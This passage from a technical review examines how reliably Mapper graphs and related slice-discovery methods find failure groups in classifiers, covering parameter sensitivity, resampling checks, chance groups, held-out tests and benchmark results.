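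- The lens values of any two joined inputs differ by less than $gr$, the width of an overlap. Otherwise a connection could jump across an overlap without leaving an input in it.

These conditions lead to a rule for choosing the settings automatically. From $n$ inputs, the user draws a random subset of slightly fewer than $n/\ln n$, which is about 1,080 for a sample of 10,000, and sets $\delta$ to the largest distance from any input to the subset. The user then divides the largest lens difference between two joined inputs by $g$ and sets the interval length just above the result. Carrière and colleagues averaged $\delta$ over 100 random subsets and set $g$ to 40%.

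If the largest difference is 0.06, for instance, $r$ is about 0.15, and a lens that runs from 0 to 1 needs about ten intervals. If $\omega(\delta)$ is also 0.06, the bound is 0.27. A missing feature counts as half its span, so the theorem guarantees only features that span more than 0.54, over half the lens's range, though smaller ones may also appear.

Carrière and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method can converge on the Reeb graph faster than Mapper by more than a logarithmic factor. That rate can still be very slow. If the data vary in $b$ independent directions and the lens is smooth, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/b}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. Halving the error takes about four times as many inputs when $b = 2$ and about a million times as many when $b = 20$.

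#### Confidence regions for branches and holes

Carrière and colleagues used the bootstrap to find out which features of a graph are reliable. They drew $n$ inputs from the sample with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and built a new graph from them. They repeated this 100 times and found the distance from the original graph that contained 85% of the new graphs. A branch or hole that is small relative to this distance could be an artefact.

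The method confirmed the two flares in Singh and colleagues' diabetes data. In 72 photographs of a toy duck taken from different angles, Mapper found the loop that the rotation should produce, but there were too few images for the bootstrap to distinguish it from an artefact. *Topological Data Analysis of Single-cell Hi-C Contact Maps* (2018), which studies how DNA folds inside individual cells, also uses the bootstrap because the rule for choosing settings does not provide confidence regions.

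Carrière and colleagues did not prove that the bootstrap is valid for Mapper. They proved that another method is valid, but it needs far more data. Its confidence regions for a Klein bottle, a closed surface often used as a test case, were still very large with ten million points.

Even a valid confidence region would apply only to the sizes of branches and holes, not to which inputs they contain. This matters in a search for failures because a graph could keep both its flares while a third of the inputs moved from one to the other, and the error rate of each flare could change completely.

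### Image embeddings and several lenses

Embeddings of photographs are unlikely to satisfy the theorem's conditions. Nobody knows whether they lie on a smooth shape, and the permitted range for $\delta$ depends on how that unknown shape bends. The condition on gaps is hardest to meet for rare inputs, which are often what a search for failures is meant to find. A $\delta$ large enough to bridge the gaps between a few unusual photographs may join unrelated groups where photographs are plentiful.

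The condition on the lens is a problem when the lens is a predicted probability. A confident classifier may give two neighbouring photographs probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 for the same class. The largest difference between neighbours is then at least 0.9, and with an overlap of 40% the automatic rule sets the interval length to at least 2.25. Since probabilities run from 0 to 1, a single interval would contain every photograph, and the lens would have no effect. GTDA's smoothing step reduces such jumps.

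For digits, Fibers of Failure uses the probability the model gives to the true digit as its lens. This value can jump even if the model's output barely changes. For example, two nearly identical scrawls may be labeled 4 and 9. If the model gives both images a probability of 0.95 for 4 and 0.05 for 9, the lens value is 0.95 for the image labeled 4 and 0.05 for the one labeled 9.

Both theorems also require a single lens. The Fibers of Failure experiments used three or four, and GTDA used up to 2,000. Carrière and Oudot give an example of what can go wrong with two lenses. They cover a flat disc with five overlapping sets, using the two coordinates of each point as lenses, and the resulting nerve is a sphere, which has a cavity that the disc doesn't have.

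Some theory covers Mapper with several lenses. Carrière and Oudot cite a proof by Munch and Wang that Mapper approaches the correct result as the boxes shrink, but the proof gives no guarantee for boxes of a fixed size. Carrière and Michel (2019), who applied Mapper to the probabilities of three classes, give error bounds for a slightly modified version of the algorithm.

### What noise and new settings do

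A single outlier can ruin a cover made of equal intervals. Suppose 999 inputs have lens values between 0 and 10, and one has a value of 100. If ten intervals cover this range with 20% overlap, each is 12.2 long, so the first contains all 999 ordinary inputs. Removing the outlier shortens the intervals to 1.22 and spreads the same inputs over all ten.

Outliers can also merge separate clusters. With single linkage and a cutoff of 1.0, two clusters 1.6 apart stay separate, but one input halfway between them is 0.8 from each and joins them. If one cluster contains mostly errors and the other mostly correct answers, the merger can hide the failure group.

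Carrière and colleagues call this sensitivity an important drawback of Mapper. They built graphs of a crater-shaped set of points with many combinations of settings, and some branches and loops appeared and disappeared from one combination to the next. For a noisy version of the crater, they first filtered the points by their distances to their ten nearest neighbours. Small loops and separate components remained, but the bootstrap marked those probably due to noise as possible artefacts.

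Part of the difficulty comes from the clustering step. Murugan and Robertson (2019), in *An Introduction to Topological Data Analysis for Physicists*, note that it has proved hard to design clustering algorithms that tolerate noise and do not depend on the initial settings or the distance measure. The effects of changing the cutoff and the number of intervals can also cancel out in one part of a graph but not in another.

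Changing the dissimilarity can alter the graph more thoroughly, because it changes which inputs count as neighbours. Yan and colleagues' graphs of the word "since", for example, changed from layer to layer. A failure group that depends on the choice of layer may still be real, but anyone reporting it should name the layer.

#### GTDA's sensitivity test

Liu and colleagues tested GTDA's two most influential settings, the size limit for splitting and the overlap, on the Amazon products. They varied one setting at a time and compared the pictures by eye.

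| Setting varied | Other setting | Range in which the same confusions were visible | Effect of higher values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Overlap of 1% | 100 to 200 | Different categories mix, and small ones such as "Routers" lose their structure |
| Overlap | Size limit of 100 | 0.5% to 1.5% | Different categories mix, and some components become too large to draw |

Throughout both ranges, "Networking Products" visibly overlapped with "Routers", and part of "Data Storage" with "Computer Components". *Topological structure of complex predictions* concludes that the results are stable and leaves open how to choose the settings automatically.

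The evidence supports a narrower conclusion because both confusions involve whole product categories, which are much easier to see than a group like the seven mislabelled cars. Liu and colleagues did not report the same test for the photographs, and their 100 retrained models gave different predictions but used the same settings. They also did not compare which products belonged to each group, so a group could have gained or lost many members without changing the overall picture.

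The test did not cover whether GTDA's output depends on the order in which the classes are listed. It may, because all the rescaled lenses have the same spread at the first split if the neighbour graph is connected. Later splits might make the order unimportant. A user could check by shuffling the class order and running GTDA again.

### Ensembles, automatic settings and resampling

A user can measure how much a graph varies instead of trying to satisfy the theorems' conditions. *A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms* (Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues, 2019) starts from a measure of instability for ordinary clustering. To compute it, one draws two samples from the same source and clusters both with the same settings. In each clustering, points outside the sample join the cluster of their nearest sampled point. The instability is the expected share of points on which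 the two clusterings disagree, after matching their labels as well as possible.

For example, if one clustering splits five inputs into ABC and DE, and another splits them into AB and CDE, only C changes cluster, so the difference is 1/5. Instability is the average difference over many pairs of samples.

Belchí and colleagues extended this measure to whole Mapper graphs. Unlike the bottleneck distance, it depends on the size of each cluster, so losing a cluster of 300 inputs matters more than losing a cluster of three. It works with any cover, including one made from several lenses, and the data need not lie on a smooth shape, but the theory assumes that the clustering problem has a single best solution.

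In their experiments, instability tended to be high at settings where the graph's structure was changing, so they recommend settings at which instability reaches a local minimum. A graph with a single node containing every input is perfectly stable but shows no failure modes, so low instability alone is not enough. A single instability score for the whole graph can also hide an unstable failure group among hundreds of stable nodes.

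Other remedies change how Mapper builds the graph. Madukpe and colleagues list two ensemble versions, which combine many graphs. Kang and Lim applied theirs to diabetes data in 2021, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues applied theirs to breast cancer data in 2023. An ensemble reduces the influence of any single choice of settings, but the user still has to choose the range of settings and how to combine the graphs.

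The review also lists methods that choose the cover from the data. G-Mapper (2023) repeatedly splits intervals using a statistical test of the lens values inside them. D-Mapper (2025) fits a probability distribution to the lens values. Tao and Ge, who developed it, tested it on artificial data and on RNA data from SARS-CoV-2. *MAPLE* (2026) chooses its cover by balancing two sources of prediction error. A cover that suits the lens values or improves predictions on average may still divide a small failure group in an unhelpful place. The user also still has to choose the lens and the dissimilarity.

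Ball Mapper replaces the lens and cover with a single radius, so a user can easily try 20 values of it. Trying 20 values for each of three settings would require 8,000 graphs. The graph still depends on the dissimilarity measure and usually on which points are the centres of the balls.

Resampling works with any of these methods, and its main drawback is the computing time. The table estimates this time from Liu and colleagues' running times for GTDA. The estimates include building the neighbour graph but not computing the embeddings, which only has to be done once.

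| Dataset | Inputs | One graph | 100 graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette photographs | 13,394 | 12 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Chest X-rays | 112,120 | 61 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-50 | 1,331,167 | 7.4 hours | 31 days |

For all but the largest dataset, time is no reason to rely on a single graph.

### A check for recurring groups

A user can test each failure group separately by looking for it in many rebuilt graphs. This requires a way to decide whether two groups are the same. The Jaccard overlap of two sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of inputs they share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

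$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Suppose the original graph has a failure group of 40 photographs of road signs with glare. A user rebuilds the graph from a random 80% of the photographs, which includes 32 of the 40. The new graph has a failure group of 35 photographs, 28 of them from the original group. The comparison should leave out the eight photographs missing from the new sample, because they could not appear in the new graph. The union of the two groups then contains $32 + 35 - 28 = 39$ photographs, and the overlap is 28/39, or 0.72. Including the eight missing photographs would lower it to 28/47, or 0.60.

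The whole check has five steps:

1. Fix the rule for picking failure groups, including the minimum size and error rate, and apply it to the original graph. The same rule must apply to every later graph.
2. Rebuild the graph on the full data over a grid of settings around the original ones. Three resolutions, three overlaps and three clustering cutoffs give 27 combinations.
3. Rebuild it with the original settings on 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the inputs. Subsets without repeated inputs work better here than the bootstrap, because copies of the same photograph would fill its list of nearest neighbours.
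4. For each original group, find the failure group in each new graph with the largest Jaccard overlap, and count it as a match if the overlap is above 0.5.
5. Keep the groups that find a match in at least 80% of the graphs in step 2 and at least 80% of those in step 3.

The threshold of 0.5 has a convenient property. A match must contain more than half of the original group's inputs, so two separate groups in the same graph cannot both qualify. The figure of 80% is only a convention, and a report should give the actual counts. They could look like this for three groups:

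| Group | Matches over 27 settings | Matches over 100 subsets | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs with glare | 25 | 91 | The group is stable |
| Signs behind branches | 8 | 95 | It depends on the chosen settings |
| Signs with stickers | 24 | 41 | It depends on a few photographs |

A group that fails the check may have split or merged rather than disappeared. If a finer cover divides the 40 signs into two groups of 20, each has an overlap of 0.5 with the original, and neither counts as a match. The user can detect the split by recording how much of each new group comes from the original, which in this case is all of it. The user could then look at the two halves and decide whether they show different problems.

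Counting the groups in each graph doesn't show whether the same groups appear in all of them. Carlsson and colleagues could have matched the groups across their five graphs of digits by comparing each pair of graphs on the images both contained.

This check provides no statistical guarantee, which is also Carrière and colleagues' criticism of the common practice of choosing settings in a range where the graph looks stable. The subsets also resemble one another, since any two share about 80% of their inputs. A harder test would split the data into two halves and build a graph from each. The halves have no inputs in common, so the user could assign each input in one half to the group of its nearest neighbour in the other, as Belchí and colleagues do, and then calculate the overlap.

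The errors in every subset also come from the same dataset. If a model got eight out of ten similar photographs wrong by chance, most subsets would contain six or more of those errors, and the group could recur in nearly every graph.

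## Whether a high-error group is a real failure mode

A failure group that recurs under many Mapper settings can still be due to chance, because every graph is built from the same errors. Testing the model on new inputs of that kind can show whether it really does worse on them. Even a real failure group is of little use if nobody can say what its members have in common.

### How many groups chance produces

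Suppose a model gets 10% of its inputs wrong, entirely at random, and a graph has 200 separate nodes of 15 inputs each. A node contains 1.5 errors on average. The probability that a particular node contains five or more is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{15-k} \approx 0.0127$$

About 2.5 of the 200 nodes will therefore have an error rate of at least 33%, more than three times the model's average. Someone who looks for such nodes has a 92% chance of finding at least one.

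The nodes of a Mapper graph overlap, which does not change the expected number of high-error nodes but makes them more likely to appear together. If two nodes share 10 of their 15 inputs and one has five or more errors, the other has about a 31% chance of also having five or more, compared with 1.3% if they shared none. Random errors can therefore produce a connected region of high error, the pattern that users of these graphs look for. Such a region also looks better supported than it is, because the shared errors count twice.

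A shuffling test takes the overlap into account. The user keeps the graph, randomly reassigns the errors to inputs, applies the same rule for picking groups, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real errors give four failure groups and 300 of the shuffles give four or more, the four groups are no evidence of a pattern. When prediction error is one of the lenses, the user must instead rebuild the graph after each shuffle, because the graph depends on the errors. *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) covers the same difficulty in medicine, where it arises when Mapper users claim to have found a new subtype of a disease.

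Passing a shuffling test based on the number of groups shows only that errors are related to similarity somewhere in the graph. Most models make more errors on some kinds of input than others, so many graphs will pass. To find out which groups are real failure modes, the user has to test each one.

### Testing groups on held-out data

The standard remedy is to define the groups on one part of the data, then assign held-out inputs to them and measure the error rates on those. A group that had 5 errors in 15 by chance will have an error rate of about 10%, the average, on the new inputs. The rate for a real failure mode will usually fall too, because groups chosen for their high error rates tend to have had some extra errors by chance, but it should stay above the average.

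Suppose five groups each receive 40 held-out inputs, and the model's overall error rate is 10%. Chance alone gives four errors per group on average. It gives eight or more with a probability of 0.042, and ten or more with a probability of 0.005. Eight errors would be significant at the 5% level if there were only one group. But five groups give five chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 1%. At that threshold, ten errors are significant but eight are not.

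The correction covers the five groups, not the 200 nodes, because the held-out data wasn't used to choose among the nodes. If the user redraws the groups after seeing the results and tests them on the same inputs again, each additional attempt counts as another test.

A small group can fail this test even if it is a real weakness of the model. A group with a true error rate of 30% has about an 80% chance of passing with 40 held-out inputs. With 15 inputs, it needs six errors to pass, and its chance falls to 28%.

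These checks work only if the held-out inputs are new. The final test of the noisy digits reused the handwriting from the training data, and BluelightAI calculated its error rates on the same questions it had used to choose the groups.

### Assigning inputs without knowing the errors

A held-out test also needs a rule for deciding which new inputs belong to a group. If the rule depends on whether the model was wrong, the test is circular.

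In the earlier example with alternating probabilities, Mapper put the errors A, C, E and L in their own node because error was the lens. Suppose a user assigns new inputs to that node if $x$ is between 1.0 and 2.7 and the probability of the true class is below 0.4. Every input that meets this rule is an error by definition, so the held-out error rate is 100%, even though inputs in that range are no harder than others.

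Real images can mislead in the same way. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10% would make the model look wrong on all such photographs.

A sound rule for assigning new inputs to the group can be applied before anyone knows the right answer. One option is to assign an input to the group that most of its nearest neighbours belong to, counting neighbours that the model got right as well as wrong. Another is to train a classifier to recognise the group from the inputs, as Carlsson and colleagues did to correct predictions. A written description, such as "signs photographed with a flash", is harder to write because a person must be able to apply it without seeing the model's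 answers. It is also the most useful, since it lets the user test the failure mode itself and not just a region of the embedding.

### Finding failures that are already known

Slice discovery methods have the same aim as a Mapper graph coloured by error, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly. They usually run a method on a model with a known weakness and check whether the method finds that weakness.

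Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 such cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Each case had a trained model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and others reflected a misleading correlation the model had learned. For example, a model trained on photographs in which birds usually appear against the sky may report a bird whenever it detects sky.

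Their own method, also called Domino, uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It treats each slice $S_j$ as a cloud of points with its own mixture of true labels $y$ and predictions $\hat{y}$. For embeddings $z_i$, it chooses the slices that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary clustering of the embeddings. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the type of error, so $\gamma$ has a role similar to that of the error lens in Fibers of Failure.

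Domino found 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it also proposed a name for each slice, and its first choice was correct 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of slice.

When the models were trained on photographs, CLIP embeddings gave results nearly 15 points better than embeddings from the classifier under test, although the gap was much smaller for misleading correlations. A user of Mapper should therefore try an outside embedding as well as the model's own. On misleading correlations in photographs, Domino's clustering lost to a baseline that used no embeddings and just sorted the images by true label and predicted label. If a model relies on sky to detect birds, its false reports of birds will mostly be pictures of sky, so collecting those errors is enough to reveal the problem.

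Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted Domino on one set of data and scored it on another, as a held-out test requires. However, Domino uses the true label and the prediction to assign even new images to slices. This is acceptable for measuring overlap with a known slice, but it would make a slice's measured error rate too high.

The known slices are not entirely reliable either. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* examined 886 publicly available cases from this benchmark and found some supposedly weak slices on which the model did better than overall. A method that correctly ignored such a slice would lose points.

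#### Searching for one region at a time

Spotlight, an earlier method, does not divide up the whole dataset. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search a model's final embeddings for a ball-shaped region where its loss is high. The loss is the penalty used in training, and it is largest for confident mistakes. An input with embedding $x_i$ receives the weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

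where $\mu$ is the centre of the region and a larger $\tau$ makes it smaller. The method adjusts both to maximise the weighted average loss, subject to a minimum total weight, which was 2% of the dataset for images. Without the minimum, the region could shrink to a single bad mistake. Membership depends only on the embedding, so a user can apply the same region to held-out data.

For a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the regions included faces in profile, young children and black faces in poor light. For a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, one region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model almost always classified as negative. Nearly all the reviews with the highest loss had wrong labels, so listing them would not have revealed this problem.

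The results were weaker on chest X-rays. Spotlight picked out images with very high contrast and images with the letter R at the side, but these were also easy to notice in a list of the worst mistakes. d'Eon and colleagues were not convinced that their method had helped, and they lacked the radiology expertise to interpret the other regions.

D'Eon and colleagues also compared Spotlight with ordinary clustering, using 20 or 50 clusters per dataset. On three of the four datasets, the first region Spotlight found had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the fourth, two clusters had a higher loss but contained fewer inputs. They conclude that clustering tends to split a large region of high loss into several pieces. But Spotlight had an advantage because it searches for high loss, while the clustering did not take loss into account. The paper also does not describe a check on separate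 data.

#### Models with planted blind spots

When a method returns a group that matches no known slice, the group may be a false positive or a real but unknown weakness. Plumb and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making artificial images in which they controlled every feature. They trained models to detect whether an image contained a square, and planted one to three blind spots in each model by mislabeling chosen kinds of training images. Accuracy was near zero inside the blind spots and about 99% elsewhere.

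They counted a blind spot as found if the groups that lay at least 80% inside it together covered at least 80% of it. A group was a false discovery if no blind spot contained at least 80% of it. They then planted blind spots, such as "elephants with people", in models trained on real photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The table shows the average results.

| Method | Blind spots found, artificial images | False discoveries, artificial images | Blind spots found, photographs |
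|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot reduces the model's embeddings to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence and clusters the result. It found more blind spots than the competing methods, even though two-dimensional maps distort distances.

Even with the easier thresholds, every method did much worse on photographs. False discoveries could not be counted there, because the models may have had weaknesses that nobody planted. The low false discovery rates on artificial images may be a poor guide to ordinary use, because a model that is 99% accurate outside its blind spots makes few stray errors that could form a group by chance.

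All the methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. Results also depended on the settings, and two settings with almost the same average score could differ greatly in how well they found narrow and broad blind spots. In ordinary use, nobody knows the true blind spots, so nobody can directly tell which settings are best.

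### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still disagree on how to score these methods. *HiBug2* (2025) states that there is no standard procedure and that error slices have no ground truth. It also shows that separate slices can share a cause. One slice consisted of sitting white teddy bears. After the researchers used 20 matching images to correct the model's performance on that slice, the model also improved on slices that shared one of the two properties. Counting slices may therefore overstate how many separate problems a model has.

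Many benchmarks use precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the known slice. A group can score 100% on this measure even if it covers only 10 images from a slice of 200. *CB-SLICE* (2026) therefore also measures how much of the known slice the matching group contains. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that this coverage is hard to score, because a method may reasonably split one known slice into two or merge two into one.

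*GH-ESD* studies models that locate several objects in each image. To apply one of the older methods to this task, the paper had to count a whole image as wrong if the model got any object in it wrong. A photograph with one of its ten cars missed then counts the same as a photograph with all ten missed, which obscures the pattern the method is meant to find.

According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), groups formed by clustering embeddings are often incoherent, and newer methods instead tag the inputs before grouping them. A person or a language model first lists properties such as colour and pose, and the software then looks for combinations with high error. This gives every group a description and a membership rule that doesn't depend on the error. But it can only find failures that involve a listed property, and it greatly increases the number of groups tried. With 20 yes-or-no properties, there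 are 760 possible groups defined by the values of two properties, so correcting for multiple tests matters even more.

### What people conclude from a group

A benchmark can show that a group matches a known slice, but not that a person would recognise what the group represents. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. The model detected objects in photographs, and the researchers planted no errors in it. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images, with the model's mistakes marked, and wrote down what kind of image the model seemed to have trouble with. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of mistakes, and the students did not know which.

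The researchers then looked for up to 40 images that matched each description. They called a description correct if the model was more than 20 percentage points less accurate on these images than on typical images of the same object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Average number of images, out of 20, that fit the description |
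|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. The test itself may explain part of this advantage, because the researchers used CLIP to find matching images and Domino uses CLIP to form its groups. They also drew the matching images from the collection that the methods had searched, so the test was somewhat lenient unless they excluded the images the students had already seen.

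How well a description fitted its group made almost no difference to whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the methods pick out the errors within a coherent category. For example, a group may consist entirely of giraffes behind trees, although the model detects most giraffes behind trees. Anyone who names a group in a Mapper graph by looking at its members could also mistake a category the model usually gets right for a failure mode.

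The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. A group therefore often has no single obvious meaning, and a report that gives one person's description may leave out equally plausible alternatives. Testing each description on new images would show which is right.

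### TopoMap and deliberately faulty models

*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) compares ways of embedding and clustering test inputs so that different clusters expose different faults. It tries combinations of embeddings, such as PCA and t-SNE, with clustering algorithms, such as k-means and HDBSCAN. For each combination, it trains a neural network to recognise the clusters and measures accuracy on the pair of clusters that the network confuses most. It keeps the combination where this accuracy is highest. Despite its name, the method is not a form of Mapper.

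No combination was best for all six datasets. Handwritten digits worked best with k-means and 90 clusters, while images for steering a car worked best with t-SNE and nine clusters from a different algorithm. Common measures of cluster quality did not consistently rank these combinations highest. This also makes it hard to set up a fair baseline, because *CB-SLICE* uses one of those measures, the silhouette score, to choose the number of k-means clusters.

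Clusters that a network can recognise may still mean little to a person. De Vita and colleagues showed 80 people examples from pairs of clusters, including some difficult pairs, and asked them to assign new images to one cluster or the other. People averaged 67% on digits and 62% on small colour photographs, where guessing would give 50%. The network averaged 92% and 86%. People tended to struggle with the same pairs as the network on digits, but this relationship was weaker and not statistically significant on the photographs.

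De Vita and colleagues tested whether the clusters help find faults by using faulty versions of each model, trained, for example, with wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate. They trained the original and the faulty version 20 times each and counted a fault as detected if the two differed clearly in performance. They started with the clusters where the faulty version made the most additional mistakes and added more until they detected the fault, which took about 9% of the test inputs on average. Random selections of the same size detected the fault only 65% of the time.

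The comparison favours the clusters, because De Vita and colleagues chose them after seeing where the faulty version failed. They acknowledge that the clusters' 100% detection rate follows from how they built the selection. A fairer test would choose the clusters using half of the inputs and measure detection on the other half.

The same problem is more serious for faults that the full test set did not detect. The clusters detected many of these too, and the paper gives their advantage over random selection as 61 points in one place and 74 in another. Both figures match its tables. The 61 is an average over all six datasets, and the 74 excludes the steering images, where neither approach detected any of these faults. But some of the faulty models may not differ meaningfully from the original, because adding the least favourable clusters until a difference becomes significant can make random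 variation look like a fault.

### Regions with too few inputs

Chance can also make a weak region look safe. If a model makes no errors on $n$ independent inputs from a region, the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound for its error rate there is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model makes no errors on the inputs in a node, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate there is 63% for 3 inputs, 18% for 15 and 3% for 100. A graph coloured by error rate shows a node with 3 correct answers out of 3 in the same colour as one with 100 out of 100, although three correct answers are almost no evidence of how the model will perform on similar inputs.

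*ML Model Coverage Assessment by Topological Data Analysis Exploration* (Fakhouri, Adjed et al., 2024) addresses this problem of coverage by using topological data analysis to find regions that are underrepresented in a dataset. It assesses the dataset and the classifier together. A Mapper user can do something similar by colouring the graph a second time, using the upper limit instead of the error rate. Nodes with a low error rate but a high upper limit are where to collect more test inputs.

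A Mapper graph can only show differences in error between inputs in the dataset. If a set of road signs contains no photographs taken in snow, the graph has no node for snow and can't show the model's error in those conditions.

### Mapper and simpler clustering

No published study appears to compare Mapper graphs with slice discovery or plain clustering for finding failures in the same model. The studies of Domino, Spotlight and the benchmark of planted blind spots did not include Mapper, and the Mapper studies did not include slice discovery methods.

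The closest comparison comes from neuroscience. *MapperEEG* (2025) used Mapper to sort recordings of brain activity into two known states and compared it with k-means, DBSCAN and Gaussian mixtures. It concludes that Mapper captured structure that is hard to identify in the original 32-dimensional data. For the comparison, the researchers treated each connected component of the graph as one cluster, which ignores the edges within each component.

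Those edges are the best reason to use a graph. *Explaining the Power of Topological Data Analysis in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes Mapper's clusters as branches of a connected whole. Suppose the error rate on road signs falls from 75% to 40% to 5% along a path of nodes, and the glare in the photographs fades along the same path. This suggests that the strength of the glare matters, not just its presence. When clustering splits one large region of errors, as in d'Eon and colleagues' comparison, the graph also keeps the pieces connected.

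A graph might also help people avoid wrong descriptions. Several students in Johnson and colleagues' study wanted to see more than the 20 images in a group, and one wanted to look up other images to check a description. The researchers recommend showing people examples that contradict their hypothesis. In a Mapper graph, people could look for such examples in the low-error groups connected to a failure group. For example, if someone thinks the model fails on giraffes because they are behind trees, but the low-error groups also show giraffes behind trees, the trees are probably not the problem.

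Simpler methods have practical advantages, however. With k-means, every input belongs to exactly one cluster, so no error counts twice, and a new input joins the cluster with the nearest centre, whether or not the model gets it right. Simpler methods also have fewer settings to adjust. Someone who tries 27 combinations of Mapper settings, with 200 nodes in each graph, looks at 5,400 nodes. At the rate calculated earlier, about 69 of them would have five or more errors by chance, although many would be near copies of one another.

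Plain clusters can also have edges. De Vita and colleagues connected k-means clusters whose centres were close together, and the clusters that exposed the most faults tended to be neighbours. A user could follow the error rate along these edges without choosing a lens or a cover. Like GTDA's extra edges, these edges are weaker evidence of a gradual change than Mapper's, but it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

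Plumb and colleagues have released the code that creates the models with planted blind spots, so researchers could use these models to compare methods directly. They could run Mapper, k-means and k-means with added edges on the same embeddings, have each return ten groups, and count the blind spots found and the false discoveries. A second experiment could repeat Johnson and colleagues' study with one set of participants seeing only the groups and another also seeing each group's neighbours. If k-means with added edges did as well as Mapper in both experiments, there would be little reason to use Mapper's more complicated construction to find failure modes.
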